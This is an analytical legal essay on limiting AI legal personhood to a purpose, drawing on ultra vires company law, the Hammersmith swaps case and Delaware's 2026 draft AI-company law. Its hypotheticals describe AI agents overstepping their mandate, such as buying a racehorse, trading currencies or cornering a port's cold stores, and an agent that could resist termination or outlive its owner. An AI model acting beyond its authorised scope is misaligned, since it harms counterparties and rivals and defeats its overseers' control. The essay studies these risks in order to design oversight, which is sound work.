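# Can an AI with legal personhood be held to the rights it is granted?

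## Legal personhood and the rights it can contain

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Every living human being is one, as are companies, universities and states, and New Zealand law has counted the Whanganui River as one since 2017. So far, AI systems are not legal persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law classed them as objects everywhere it had ruled on the matter, and some US states, including Utah, have legislated against AI personhood. An AI system has no property or obligations of its own, so when it places an order today, the contract binds the firm or individual who put it to work.

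A legislature could change that by granting limited personhood, which contains only some of the usual rights and duties or holds only for a stated purpose. A statute might allow an AI system, or a company run by one, to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in order to run a single line of business. The holder would be an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions by itself, such as ordering goods or signing contracts. A right to make contracts is useful for many purposes besides the one the legislature intended. Whether anyone can hold the agent to that purpose depends first on which rights the legislature grants and how it words the limit.

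### Human beings, companies and AI-run companies

Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial persons, which are all the others. A human being becomes a natural person at birth, and under modern human rights law no state may take that status away. A legal system creates artificial persons, and a court or legislature can dissolve them. Even in the Middle Ages, artificial persons had some of a human being's legal attributes and lacked others. Monks could not own property, so their monastery had to own it. The legal theorist Visa Kurki (2023) recounts in *Legal Personhood* that Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons. They could hold assets but could not be excommunicated.

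In an AI-run company, the company is the legal person and an AI agent makes its decisions. The AI-company laws proposed in Delaware and Argentina in 2026 start from the company form. The alternative is to make the AI system itself the legal person. The two arrangements can look alike from outside because in both an AI signs and something non-human owes the money. Kurki's notion of a "legal platform", a bundle of rights and duties considered apart from whoever uses it, helps explain the difference. A vet called Mary who founds Mary Inc. has two platforms, one in her own name and one for the practice, and she can sign through either. She can sell Mary Inc., but the platform in her own name stays with her for life.

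The owners of an AI-run company could likewise replace the model overnight without changing the company's debts, contracts or stated purpose. A limit in the founding documents therefore binds the company. The AI has no rights of its own to lose and no authority of its own to run the company. Alexander and colleagues contrast it with a grandfather who owns an art supply business. He can run the business because he is already a person and can legally control it, whereas an AI would remain an object, and an object cannot hold a right of control. The AI's decisions must therefore rest on some human's authority or a special rule in the statute.

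Kurki observes that lawmakers can protect a mountain either by making it a legal person or by setting up a body to manage it, and that the two might work in much the same way. An AI, unlike a mountain, acts, so it matters a good deal whether a sanction applies to the system that acted or to the company around it.

Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks the company is a poor model for an AI person. A company's decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to the people who built it. Those people could also use the AI's legal personhood to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were its own legal person and owned nothing, a victim could sue it but would recover nothing. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Much of his argument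 concerns who pays, and a legislature could address that part by requiring assets or insurance up front.

### The bundle theory

Most lawyers have treated legal personhood as all-or-nothing. On what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, whatever holds rights or duties (or, in some versions, has the capacity to hold them) is a person, and everything else is a thing. Limited personhood is hard to fit into this view, and so are several real cases. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War were non-persons for most purposes but persons for criminal liability. Virginia's legislature gave small delivery robots the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian, in a statute that also gives rights to bicycles. Yet few people would call the robot a person because of that statute, and a driver who destroyed one would presumably owe compensation to its owner.

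Kurki instead proposes the bundle theory, in which legal personhood consists of separate "incidents". The familiar kinds of person hold all or nearly all of them. The passive incidents, which even a newborn can have, are protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; the capacity to own property and to be party to a contract through a representative; immunity from being owned; standing in court; and the legal status of a crime victim. The active incidents require some ability to act. They are the power to manage one's own legal affairs, for example by making contracts, and legal responsibility for crimes and other wrongs. An entity can hold some incidents without others, and can hold enough of them to count as a person for limited purposes. Kurki admits that, under this theory, no sharp line separates persons from everything else.

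A grant of legal personhood to an AI would include the right to own property, standing to sue, the power to make contracts and some liability. It would leave out the protection of life and liberty. It might also leave out immunity from being owned, because on Kurki's account the same entity can be both a person and property, each to a limited extent. For example, a statute could let an AI own a warehouse while a firm still owned the AI.

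Legal power, the ability to change legal relations by an act, also comes in degrees. In Kurki's example, Finnish law lets a child block a change in their own religious affiliation from the age of twelve. From fifteen, the child can join or leave a religious community with the written consent of the people who have custody, and an adult needs nobody's consent. Kurki grades AI systems in a similar way, on three scales: how separate the AI's bundle of rights is from its owner's, how independently it can make contracts, and how far the AI itself is held responsible. The middle positions, which are the most relevant to a cautious legislature, include a bundle that the state can revoke, contracts that somebody else can cancel afterwards, and responsibility that falls on the AI only in some cases. A drafter cannot combine these entirely freely, because an AI that must pay compensation, for instance,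 has to control some property to pay it from.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply the bundle idea to AI in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to assign to an AI, and set aside what an AI really is. Their model is property law, where someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. One of their main cases is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then does harm, the victim has nobody to sue. They would give such an agent a bundle of rights and responsibilities and an "address", a stable identity under which courts can find and sanction it.

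One of their sketches comes close to personhood for a single purpose. A "Chartered Autonomous Entity" would have rights to perpetuity, property and contract, and duties of mandate adherence, transparency, systemic non-harm and self-maintenance. Their "Flexible Autonomous Entity" is the same except that it has no duty of mandate adherence. That duty is therefore all that restricts the chartered entity to its purpose, and the sketch leaves open what happens to a contract that the entity makes in breach of it.

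### Three ways to write a limit

Having permission to do something differs from having the legal power to do it, and a legislature can take away either one. For example, if a statute creates an AI person to arrange sea freight, the legislature could take away its permission to arrange freight or its legal power to do so.

- **Withhold the power.** The statute gives the AI no power to borrow. It signs a loan agreement anyway, and no loan contract comes into being. A Finnish fifteen-year-old who tries to join a church without the required consent is in the same position: the attempt changes nothing.
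- **Impose a duty.** The AI can make any contract it likes but must stick to freight. It buys a racehorse. The horse is now its property, the seller keeps the price, and a regulator fines the AI. Mandate adherence, as Leibo and colleagues frame it, is a limit of this sort.
- **Attach a condition.** The AI is a person only for as long as it deals in freight alone. Buying the horse ends its registration, and with it the ability to own or sign anything further. Leibo and colleagues propose registration that the authorities can revoke, and they compare an agent struck off the register to a medieval outlaw, from whom the courts had withdrawn the law's protection.

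Each technique makes a breach harm different people. Withholding the power harms the lender, who may have paid out money on a contract that does not exist. A duty harms the AI, provided that it has something to lose and somebody notices the breach. A condition harms everyone with business pending, including customers whose cargo is at sea. The techniques can also be mixed. In the middle position on Kurki's scale, for example, someone may cancel the AI's contracts afterwards, but each contract is valid until that person does so.

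### Acts nobody thought to forbid

The loan and the racehorse are easy cases because the grant rules them out. But an act is out of scope whenever it falls outside what those who granted the rights intended, even if the wording doesn't forbid it. For example, the freight AI might lease every cold store in a port so that its rivals have nowhere to put their fish, or sue small hauliers over trivial delays until they sell up. Storage leases and claims for late delivery are ordinary parts of the freight business. The AI would have the power to do both, and it would breach no duty and meet every condition of its status.

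Acts of this second sort are much harder to stop, because all three techniques work only against an act that exceeds a limit. A court could try to supply a limit by interpreting the statute according to its purpose. But then the validity of an ordinary lease would depend on why the AI wanted it, which the landlord has no way of knowing. The legislature could amend the statute, but only after someone discovered the scheme, and the amendment would usually apply only to future acts.

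The law could also list the permitted acts one by one and withhold every other power. That would prevent more unwanted acts, but it would remove much of the reason for using an agent, which is valuable largely because it finds means that nobody had listed. *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, 2021) describes the systems that raise the question of personhood as ones in which designers and users may set the top-level goals, while the system itself chooses the lower-level goals that serve them. A clause that states a purpose applies to the top-level goals, but a decision such as leasing all the cold stores is made at the lower level.

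### Whether a partial person makes legal sense

Alexander and colleagues doubt that a half-way status can work. They judge each option by whether it keeps the law coherent, meaning that the law makes sense as a whole, without contradictory or ad hoc rules. They hold that there are two mutually exclusive kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. It recognises non-fictional persons, so far only human beings, because of what they already are. Alexander and colleagues argue that an AI must be an object, have a fictional person attached to it, or be fully recognised as a non-fictional person, and they expect hybrids to fail. They would keep treating today's systems as objects, but they tentatively favour full personhood for some future systems with sufficiently human-like capabilities.

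They raise three main objections to the company-style version. The first, which they call the non-identity problem, is that a fictional person is an arrangement of rights and duties, while an AI is a physical thing running on physical machines, so creating the arrangement gives the AI itself no rights. The second, the derogability problem, is that a state can take back whatever it gives a fictional person. Courts dissolve companies, or "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the people behind them liable, but freedom from slavery is worth having only if nobody can revoke it. The third is that company-style personhood carries the wrong rights. It leaves out liberty and the vote, and adding the vote would give extra votes to whoever controlled the company.

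A functionalist, who judges a legal status by the purposes it serves, has a good reply. Four years earlier, Novelli and colleagues described legal personality as a category that holds bundles of rights and obligations together, linking certain facts to certain legal effects. The reasons for choosing a particular bundle can be practical, such as encouraging economic initiatives. Alexander and colleagues themselves cite Novelli for the view that personality has many functional benefits. On this view, derogability is a merit, because a legislature that grants rights for one purpose wants to be able to take them back. It also has no wish to include liberty or the vote. Alexander and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that derogability "might not matter enormously" if the reasons for AI personhood lay in tort or business law, and that non-identity might be no problem if the aim were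 only to give injured people someone to sue. Their objections count against personhood granted for the AI's own sake, but most of them don't apply to a narrow commercial grant.

Alexander and colleagues' historical argument is harder to dismiss. Roman slaves came to run businesses and acquired some of their owners' legal capacities, yet under early Roman law nobody could sue them, and the strain led to reform. Canadian women could vote in federal elections from 1918 but did not count as persons who could sit in the Senate until a 1929 ruling. Kurki cites Roman slaves as evidence that partial personhood exists, while Alexander and colleagues cite them as evidence that it does not last. Both can be right, and a legislature that wants its grant to stay narrow has to worry about whether partial personhood lasts.

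These cases have a weakness as evidence about AI, though. Slaves and women were human beings whom the law had wrongly excluded, so the pressure was towards full status. Companies have held property and made contracts since Roman times without voting or marrying, and that limited status has proved workable. Which precedent an AI person would follow depends partly on what people come to want from it. Alexander and colleagues expect the pressure to come from people who wish to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. People would have little reason to campaign for the liberty of a system that books cargo space.

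## Purpose limits in company law and why most were given up

Companies still have a limited set of rights, but they are now largely free of limits on what they may use those rights for. In Victorian Britain, a company could make a valid contract only for the purposes in its founding documents. Today an ordinary business company in the UK or Delaware can make one for almost any purpose. Legislatures gave up the old limit even though it was powerful, largely because it harmed people who had traded with a company in good faith.

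### The ultra vires rule

Before there were general company statutes, American state legislatures created each corporation by a separate statute that set out its powers and responsibilities, according to the textbook *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, on Open Casebook. A corporation that exceeded its powers acted ultra vires, which is Latin for "beyond the powers". Such an action could be void, meaning that it had no legal effect. The rule also applied to some harmless actions, such as gifts to charity, which were once ultra vires for a business corporation, according to another chapter on Open Casebook.

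General statutes later allowed founders to create a company by registering a document. In Britain this document, the memorandum of association, had to state the company's "objects", the purposes it existed to pursue. The leading case on a company that acted outside its objects is Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1875.

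The Ashbury company's main objects were to make, sell and hire out railway carriages. It agreed to finance Riche and his brother in building a railway from Antwerp to Tournai, in Belgium. It later backed out, and Riche sued. The company argued that it had never had the power to make the contract.

The judges in the court below had split evenly. Mr Justice Blackburn thought that a corporation could make any contract unless the legislature had taken that power away, and he found no sign that Parliament had. He read the memorandum as limiting what the managers and the majority could impose on a minority of shareholders, but thought that a contract with an outsider would still bind the company. The House of Lords disagreed and held that a contract outside the company's objects was void, so Riche could not enforce his.

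Lord Cairns added that the contract would still have been invalid if every shareholder had agreed to it. Shareholders can normally approve a deal that their directors had no authority to make, because they could have given the directors that authority. Here an Act of Parliament left the company itself without the power, so the shareholders could not grant it. Similarly, if a statute gave an AI person no power to borrow, its owners could not make a loan valid by agreeing to it afterwards.

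Blackburn later accepted the rule, or at least applied it. By 1880 he was sitting in the House of Lords himself, and in a case about the Great Eastern Railway he explained that when Parliament creates a corporation for a particular purpose, anything it does not expressly or impliedly authorise counts as prohibited. The word "impliedly" matters because no drafter can list every ordinary act of a business, such as hiring a clerk. The courts therefore had to allow acts that were incidental to the stated purpose and decide case by case which acts qualified.

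### How drafters escaped

A company could do only what its memorandum listed, so drafters could avoid the limit by listing everything. The memorandum of Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, registered in 1910, had thirty heads of objects, by the count in the legal database Casemine. Under a final clause, each head was to be read as independent, so that no court could treat rubber and tobacco as the real business and the rest as mere support for it. The company went on to underwrite shares in another company, an activity far removed from growing rubber.

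In Cotman v Brougham (1918), the House of Lords held that the company had the power to do so. The registrar had accepted its wide memorandum, and the statute made the registrar's certificate conclusive evidence that the company had met the requirements for registration. Whatever the judges thought of the memorandum, nobody could reopen the matter in court eight years later.

The rule failed here because the people it was meant to restrain wrote the limit themselves. A legislature could prevent this by writing an AI person's purpose into the statute, where no founder could add to it. If it instead let each AI-run company file its own purpose clause, the company could again list so many purposes that the clause restricted very little, and an AI could draft a much longer list with no more effort.

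By this stage the rule gave shareholders and creditors little protection, but it could still harm outsiders. The law treated anyone who dealt with a company as having read its registered memorandum, so a supplier who had never seen the memorandum could deliver goods and then discover that the contract was void.

### Protecting outsiders by statute

Section 31 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* reverses the old default, so a company's objects are now unrestricted unless its articles (its internal rules) specifically restrict them. Even if a company adopts a restriction, section 39 prevents anyone from challenging the validity of its acts on the ground that its constitution deprived it of capacity.

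Full capacity would not be enough by itself, because a company acts through its directors, and their authority might still be limited. Section 40 therefore treats the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in the constitution, in favour of anyone who deals with the company in good faith. The outsider has no duty to ask about limits. The law presumes good faith until someone proves otherwise, and knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not by itself bad faith.

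In 1875 a company had no power to act outside its objects. Parliament has since replaced that limit on the company's power with a duty on its directors, so a company can now act outside its objects, but its directors breach their duty if they make it do so. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain that restricted objects also restrict the directors' powers, and that directors have a specific duty to abide by the constitution.

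Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, reached a similar position through section 124 of its General Corporation Law. Justia's *2012 Delaware Code* (2012) gives the section's text, under which no act of a corporation is invalid because the corporation lacked the capacity or power to do it. Anyone who wants to raise the lack of power can do so only in the proceedings the section lists. In the January 2026 version in FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, the last two are a claim by the corporation against its officers or directors and an action by the state's Attorney General.

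| Who objects | In the UK | In Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder | Can ask a court to stop an act beyond the directors' powers, but not one that the company is already legally bound to carry out | Can ask a court to stop the act. The court may set aside an existing contract if every party to it is in the case and the result is fair, and may award compensation, though not for lost profits |
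| The company | Can claim against its directors for breach of duty | Can claim its losses from present or former officers and directors, if necessary through a receiver or through shareholders suing on its behalf |
| The Attorney General | Has no role under these sections | Can sue to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the corporation |
| The other party to the contract | Cannot escape the contract by pointing to the purpose limit | Cannot escape it either |

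A shareholder who objects late has much weaker remedies. A commentator for Widener Law describes a Delaware case in which a shareholder claimed that a merger violated the company's charter. The shareholder had not asked for an injunction to stop the merger, so section 124 barred the claim to undo it, but the claim that the directors had breached their duties went ahead. The commentator was somewhat surprised, having understood the section to cover only ultra vires acts in the traditional sense. If the court was right, the protection for completed deals is wider than many lawyers had assumed.

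### Where strict limits survive

Charities are a partial exception. In the UK, sections 39 and 40 protect someone who deals with a charitable company only if they did not know it was a charity, or if they gave full value and did not know that the act was outside its constitution or its directors' powers. Someone who receives a gift from a charity for an improper purpose can therefore lose it, while someone who sells the charity a van at the market price is protected if they did not know the purchase was improper. This is a useful middle position because the loss falls on people who knew about the breach or gave little in return.

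The limits remain strict for international organisations. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court decided by 11 votes to 3 that it could not give an opinion. It held that a specialised UN agency may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities, and that the WHO's question did not.

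The Court relied on the "principle of speciality". States have general competence, but an international organisation has only the powers that its member states gave it to promote particular common interests. It may also have implied powers if they are essential to its work. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the last is "generally to take all necessary action" to attain its objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples. The Court read this broad clause narrowly. It reasoned that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that those effects would be the same whether or not a state had used the weapons legally, so the question of legality did not affect the organisation's work.

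The judges saw that if an agency had only to show that some weapon could affect its objectives, the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing, because nearly everything affects health. An AI with a narrow purpose could make the same argument. A system that exists to arrange sea freight could truthfully say that elections and interest rates affect sea freight. A court applying the principle of speciality would want a closer connection.

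The WHO's supporters also argued that the International Court of Justice should presume the request valid because the required majority of member states had voted for it. The court answered that complying with the voting rules could not cure a resolution that was ultra vires. Lord Cairns had similarly held in Ashbury that shareholders' approval could not validate a contract beyond the company's powers.

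Speciality does less to limit how a body acts within its purpose. The Court quoted its predecessor's view that the European Commission of the Danube, a body set up to manage the river, could exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricted them. On that view, the freight AI that leased every cold store in a port would probably still be acting within its purpose.

Refusing the WHO's request did outsiders little harm, because nobody had paid for anything in reliance on it. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit. Strict limits do much more harm when the act is a contract, because the other party may already have spent money in reliance on it.

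### The Hammersmith swaps

In the 1980s, English local councils began trading interest rate swaps. In a simple swap, one side pays the other a fixed rate of interest on an imaginary loan and receives a variable rate. Borrowers can use swaps to protect themselves against changes in interest rates or to bet on them. According to the Bank of England's *Local authority swaps* (1991), about 130 councils dealt with about 80 banks, and for roughly five years neither side's lawyers questioned whether councils had the power to make these deals.

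The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham was by far the heaviest user of these deals. Anthony Hill (1990), in *Legal Capacities of Statutory Bodies in Relation to Financial Dealings*, records that the notional principal of its deals (the imaginary sum on which each side calculates interest) rose from £135 million to £3,727.5 million between April 1987 and July 1988. The council's actual debts in March 1989 were £390 million. Most of the deals were bets that interest rates would fall. Rates rose, and the council stood to lose well over £100 million.

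In February 1989 the council stopped paying, and in May its auditor asked the courts to declare the deals unlawful. The council had no express power to trade swaps, but the Local Government Act 1972 allowed it to do anything "conducive or incidental to" its functions, and one of those functions was borrowing. The courts disagreed about how far this went:

- The Divisional Court held that swaps were at best "incidental to the incidental", and that all of them were beyond the council's powers.
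- The Court of Appeal held that a council could use swaps to manage the risk on its own debts, but not to trade for profit.
- The House of Lords, in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), restored the first ruling.

In *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC*, Lord Templeman began from the principle that a council, although elected, can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised. Parliament had also laid down a detailed code for council borrowing. According to a summary of the case by barristers at Maitland Chambers, that code was inconsistent with any incidental power to trade swaps.

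The Court of Appeal's test looks fairer, but a bank would have found it hard to apply. The same swap would be lawful if the council was protecting itself against a rise in rates and unlawful if it was gambling, and the bank would have to work out which. The court also left open whether a bank could enforce a swap that the council had made for the wrong purpose. The House of Lords' rule was harsher but easier to follow. The Court of Appeal was willing to allow the deals that the council made from August 1988 to limit its losses on earlier ones, but the Lords' rule made even these sensible deals void. An AI person in the same position could not hedge against losses from an ultra vires deal, because the hedge would be ultra vires too.

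Local residents, who funded the council, did not have to pay for its losing swaps, and most of the loss fell on the banks. In *Re Interest Rate Swap Litigation* (1991), the High Court cited the British Bankers' Association's estimate that replacing the void swaps would cost the banks between £500 million and £560 million. If every party returned what it had received, the banks would get back about £125 million net. The Bank of England told Parliament that some banks had asked councils for assurances that the swaps were valid, and had received them. Those assurances were worthless because a body cannot gain a power by claiming to have it.

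Handing the money back also produced odd results. Councils that had used swaps prudently and come out ahead owed their gains to the banks. By October 1991 there were 203 lawsuits in progress, and in ten of them councils were suing banks to recover their losses on swaps. Westdeutsche Landesbank, a German bank, had paid Islington council £2.5 million up front in June 1987, and the council had paid back £1,354,474.07 by June 1989. The trial judge ordered Islington to repay the difference of £1,145,525.93, as the law lords described in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). The bank spent years in court to recover its own money, and the law lords allowed it only simple interest. They were still hearing other disputes arising from *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* in 1998.

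Parliament could have validated the swaps retrospectively, and several people asked it to, but the government decided to leave the parties' legal obligations alone, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. Ordinary lenders to councils had never been at risk because, as a minister pointed out on the day of the judgment (also in Hansard), a lender does not have to ask whether a council has the power to borrow and is entitled to repayment in any case. So Parliament had protected outsiders who lent to councils, a transaction it knew councils would need, but not those who entered into swaps, for which no market existed in 1972. A drafter who tries to protect an AI's trading partners transaction by transaction is likely to leave similar gaps, since the AI may well find new kinds of transaction.

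Even councils now have more freedom, because the Localism Act 2011 gave those in England a general power to do anything an individual may do, subject to various restrictions. Plymouth City Council has since made an interest rate swap, although Waller and Dorling still thought, in *Interest rate swaps*, that lawyers would want to know how it could legally do so.

### Who would object inside an AI-run company

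When a limit makes acts beyond it void, everyone who deals with the holder has a reason to refuse deals that breach it. The limit did not stop Hammersmith from trading, because nobody had noticed it. But the whole market in council swaps closed in February 1989, the month Hammersmith stopped paying and nearly two years before the final judgment. Once banks doubted that the contracts were valid, they had good reason to stop making them. The losses fell on those who had dealt before the doubt arose.

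A purpose limit that only insiders can enforce protects outsiders who deal with the company, but it works only if an insider learns of the act in time and wants to stop it. Any purpose rule built on the modern company form has this problem, including the rules in Delaware's AI-company draft. When an AI manages the company, everyone who would usually object is in a weaker position to do so.

Shareholders have to act early, and in the UK they are too late once the company is legally bound. An AI agent might negotiate and sign a contract within minutes, and shareholders might learn of it only from the agent's own reports. They also have little reason to go to court if, for example, a freight AI takes up currency trading and makes money. If it loses money, they will object, but the contracts will already exist.

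The company itself could sue its directors, but whoever manages a company normally decides whether it sues, so the AI would have to start a lawsuit about its own conduct. It could not be the defendant either, because an AI that the law treats as an object cannot be a director. The UK currently requires at least one human director, and Delaware requires the whole board to be human, so there would be a person to sue. But a director who signs the annual filings and leaves everything else to the software is unlikely to notice a breach, let alone report it. If the company failed, a receiver could take over the claim, but the money might be gone by then.

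The law could again enforce purpose limits against outsiders. Part of the case for protecting them was that a supplier cannot be expected to study every customer's constitution, but a supplier with its own AI agent could check a public register in seconds. That would justify a rule closer to the one for charities, under which a party who knew of the breach loses protection, but not a return to the 1875 rule. Even when a purpose clause is easy to read, it can be very hard to work out whether a particular deal is incidental to it. In the Hammersmith case, the banks and their lawyers could read the statute, yet three courts could not agree on what it allowed.

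Delaware's Attorney General has no share in the profits and can ask for an injunction or for dissolution, but first has to hear about the breach. The district auditor who brought the Hammersmith case is a more promising model. He was neither a councillor nor a banker, and he gained nothing from the swaps. He had access to the council's accounts and a statutory right to take the matter to court. But he did not apply to the court until May 1989, more than five years after the council's first swap. An auditor of an AI-run company would have to check its dealings far more often, preferably before the AI signs a contract, because the law will usually uphold the contract afterwards.

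## Company forms proposed to hold an AI to one purpose

Delaware no longer limits ordinary corporations to a stated purpose, but it may do so for companies run by AI. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft law dated 2 June, would create a type of company whose powers extend only to the business described in its founding certificate. An AI agent would manage the company, and a single owner, called the member, would fund it. At first, these companies could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial that exempts participants from some rules.

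The plan grew out of a 2025 joint resolution, which could not create a sandbox without further legislation (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). That legislation is still a draft. Nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, the state's legislature, by 19 November 2026 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). The local news outlet Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

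### Getting into the Delaware sandbox

Under Chapter 80 of the draft, which sets out the sandbox, only a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company (LLC) could apply. A successful applicant would form the AI-run company and become its sole member. Chapter 81, which sets out the company form, would let an individual be the member, but Chapter 80 takes priority, so an individual would have to set up an ordinary company first.

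The applicant must describe the "innovation" it wants to test, meaning a novel use of an AI agent to conduct business, and the risks to trading partners and the public. It must also explain how it would close the trial down, including how it would quickly stop any unauthorised activity by the agent. Each innovation needs a separate application. A participant approved to book sea freight would have to apply again before trading currencies, but the approval might cover more activities if the participant had described its business as "logistics" rather than "booking sea freight".

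Both the applicant and the new company must be "adequately capitalized". The AI-run company needs enough capital for its business and must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or cash equivalents. The draft leaves Delaware's Secretary of State to set the minimum.

The application also lists every Delaware law, regulation or licence from which the applicant wants an exemption. The sandbox committee can grant only the listed exemptions, and the agency responsible for a rule can veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection law always apply, and the participant can still be liable for civil damages. An AI-run company would have a narrower purpose than its human-run competitors, but the exemptions might leave it with fewer rules to follow within that purpose.

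Finally, the applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its agent when the trial ends, or sooner if the state suspends or revokes its participation. The draft does not require the applicant to demonstrate this ability. The committee must consider whether the application shows a sufficient plan to monitor and terminate the innovation, and it could ask for more information. But it would normally have to decide within 30 days of the filing, or 60 if it extends the deadline, which leaves little time to test how an unfamiliar agent responds to attempts to stop it.

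The committee has ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. Applicants it rejects cannot appeal.

### Running the trial and ending it

Under the draft, a participant could test its innovation only with other entities, because the definition of a counterparty, the other side to a deal, excludes individuals. Quinn introduces Delaware's plan with the example of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna makes decisions about stock and prices, but the draft would not allow such a shop to sell to individual customers. It is less clear whether the agent could hire individuals, as Luna does, because employing staff is arguably not part of providing the innovation.

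Before dealing with a counterparty, the company must disclose its registration number, when the trial ends and where to complain, and must explain that Delaware does not endorse the innovation. It does not have to disclose its purpose, although the committee could require this.

The participant must keep the business records for at least two years after the trial, and the draft defines these to include all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary appoints, can inspect the records on request. The participant must also report adverse events promptly. An inspector would therefore have much better evidence than the auditor in the Hammersmith case. However, the draft does not require anyone to read the records regularly or approve any deal in advance.

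If the Administrator has reasonable grounds to believe that a participant has exceeded, or is about to exceed, the company's authorised purpose or the approved application, it can immediately suspend or revoke the participant's participation and order the company dissolved. Another ground covers acts that violate public policy or harm Delaware or its residents, which would include some acts that nobody thought to forbid. If the freight AI leased every cold store in the port of Wilmington to shut out its rivals, it would still be in the freight business, but the Administrator could plausibly call the scheme harmful to Delaware's residents. The same scheme would be harder to stop in Rotterdam, because the harm would fall mainly on people outside Delaware.

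These grounds may leave a gap because they refer to what the *participant* has done, and the participant is the owner, not the AI-run company. A court would probably treat this as loose drafting, but a participant whose agent had acted without its knowledge could argue that the grounds don't apply. It might struggle to get a court to hear that argument, though, because the draft allows appeals from the Administrator only to the committee.

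Each trial must finish within 24 months of registration. The state must put the sandbox into effect within six months of the Act's enactment. The sandbox lasts 30 months from the date it takes effect, and the Act expires 36 months after enactment. A participant with obligations to its customers must keep fulfilling them or find someone else to do so. But the AI-run company doesn't automatically dissolve when its trial ends. Chapter 81 gives it perpetual duration, subject to other Delaware law, and the draft has no provision for a company that still owns property when the Act expires.

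Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, expect the programme to leave the legislature "a full record" for deciding what to do next. But the committee's final report is due up to six months after the last trial, so the Act could expire before the report is due if the state takes the full six months it has to start the sandbox.

### Purpose and powers under Chapter 81

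An AI-run company could have any lawful purpose except banking. Its public certificate of formation must include a "reasonably detailed" statement of the nature, purpose and scope of its business. Section 81-204 lets the company sue and be sued, and do whatever is "necessary or convenient" for activities that fall within that statement.

The word "convenient" is broad enough that a freight company could presumably lease an office, borrow money to buy containers and protect itself against a rise in fuel prices. It is much more doubtful whether the company could bet on fuel prices for profit, and a trading partner might not be able to tell whether the agent was hedging or betting. The English courts had the same trouble with the Hammersmith swaps.

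The owner can amend the statement of purpose at any time, and Chapter 81 does not require the committee's consent. Because the owner writes this limit, it has the weakness that Essequibo Rubber exploited in 1910. The sandbox adds a second limit, the approved application, which the owner cannot change alone. If the owner of a freight company amended its purpose to include currency trading, the company would gain the legal power to trade currencies, but the Administrator could suspend it for doing so. If Delaware later moves the company form out of the sandbox and into permanent law, as the Secretary of State hopes, the only remaining limit would be the statement of purpose, which the owner can amend.

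### The agent and the member

The agent manages the company and is its legal agent, so its decisions can bind the company. It must comply with Chapter 81 and with the operating agreement, the company's internal rules, and must keep a signed record of each of its actions. The agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can retrain or alter the agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct.

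Under the draft, the operating agreement binds the agent whether or not the agent has signed it. But the agent owns nothing and is not a legal person, so it is hard to see what a court could order it to do. In practice, the member's remedy would be to replace the agent. Two legal presumptions in the draft are likely to have more effect. One is that the company and its agent know every fact the agent possesses or can derive, and the other is that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A company therefore could not easily escape a fraud claim by arguing that software has no intentions.

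The member has no day-to-day role but has most of the powers to control the company. It chooses the agent, can see every record, and can dissolve the company at any time. If the company has no agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new one within 30 days. Leibo and colleagues worried about an agent that keeps trading after its owner dies, but under the draft, an AI-run company in Delaware would dissolve as soon as it had no member.

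The member must act loyally and carefully towards the company. But only the member can sue in the company's name, so enforcing these duties would require the member to sue itself.

### Whether an out-of-purpose contract would bind

If the freight company's agent buys a racehorse, the Delaware General Assembly's draft has no rule on whether the seller can enforce the contract. Section 124 would keep the contract valid for an ordinary corporation, but the draft has no equivalent.

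The seller has reason to worry, because the company has power only within its statement of purpose and section 81-103 treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's public filings. This revives the rule under which Victorian suppliers lost their money because they had not read a company's memorandum. The drafters also stated that unpaid tax does not impair a company's contracts, and a court might infer that they would have included a similar provision for contracts outside the company's purpose if they had wanted those to remain valid.

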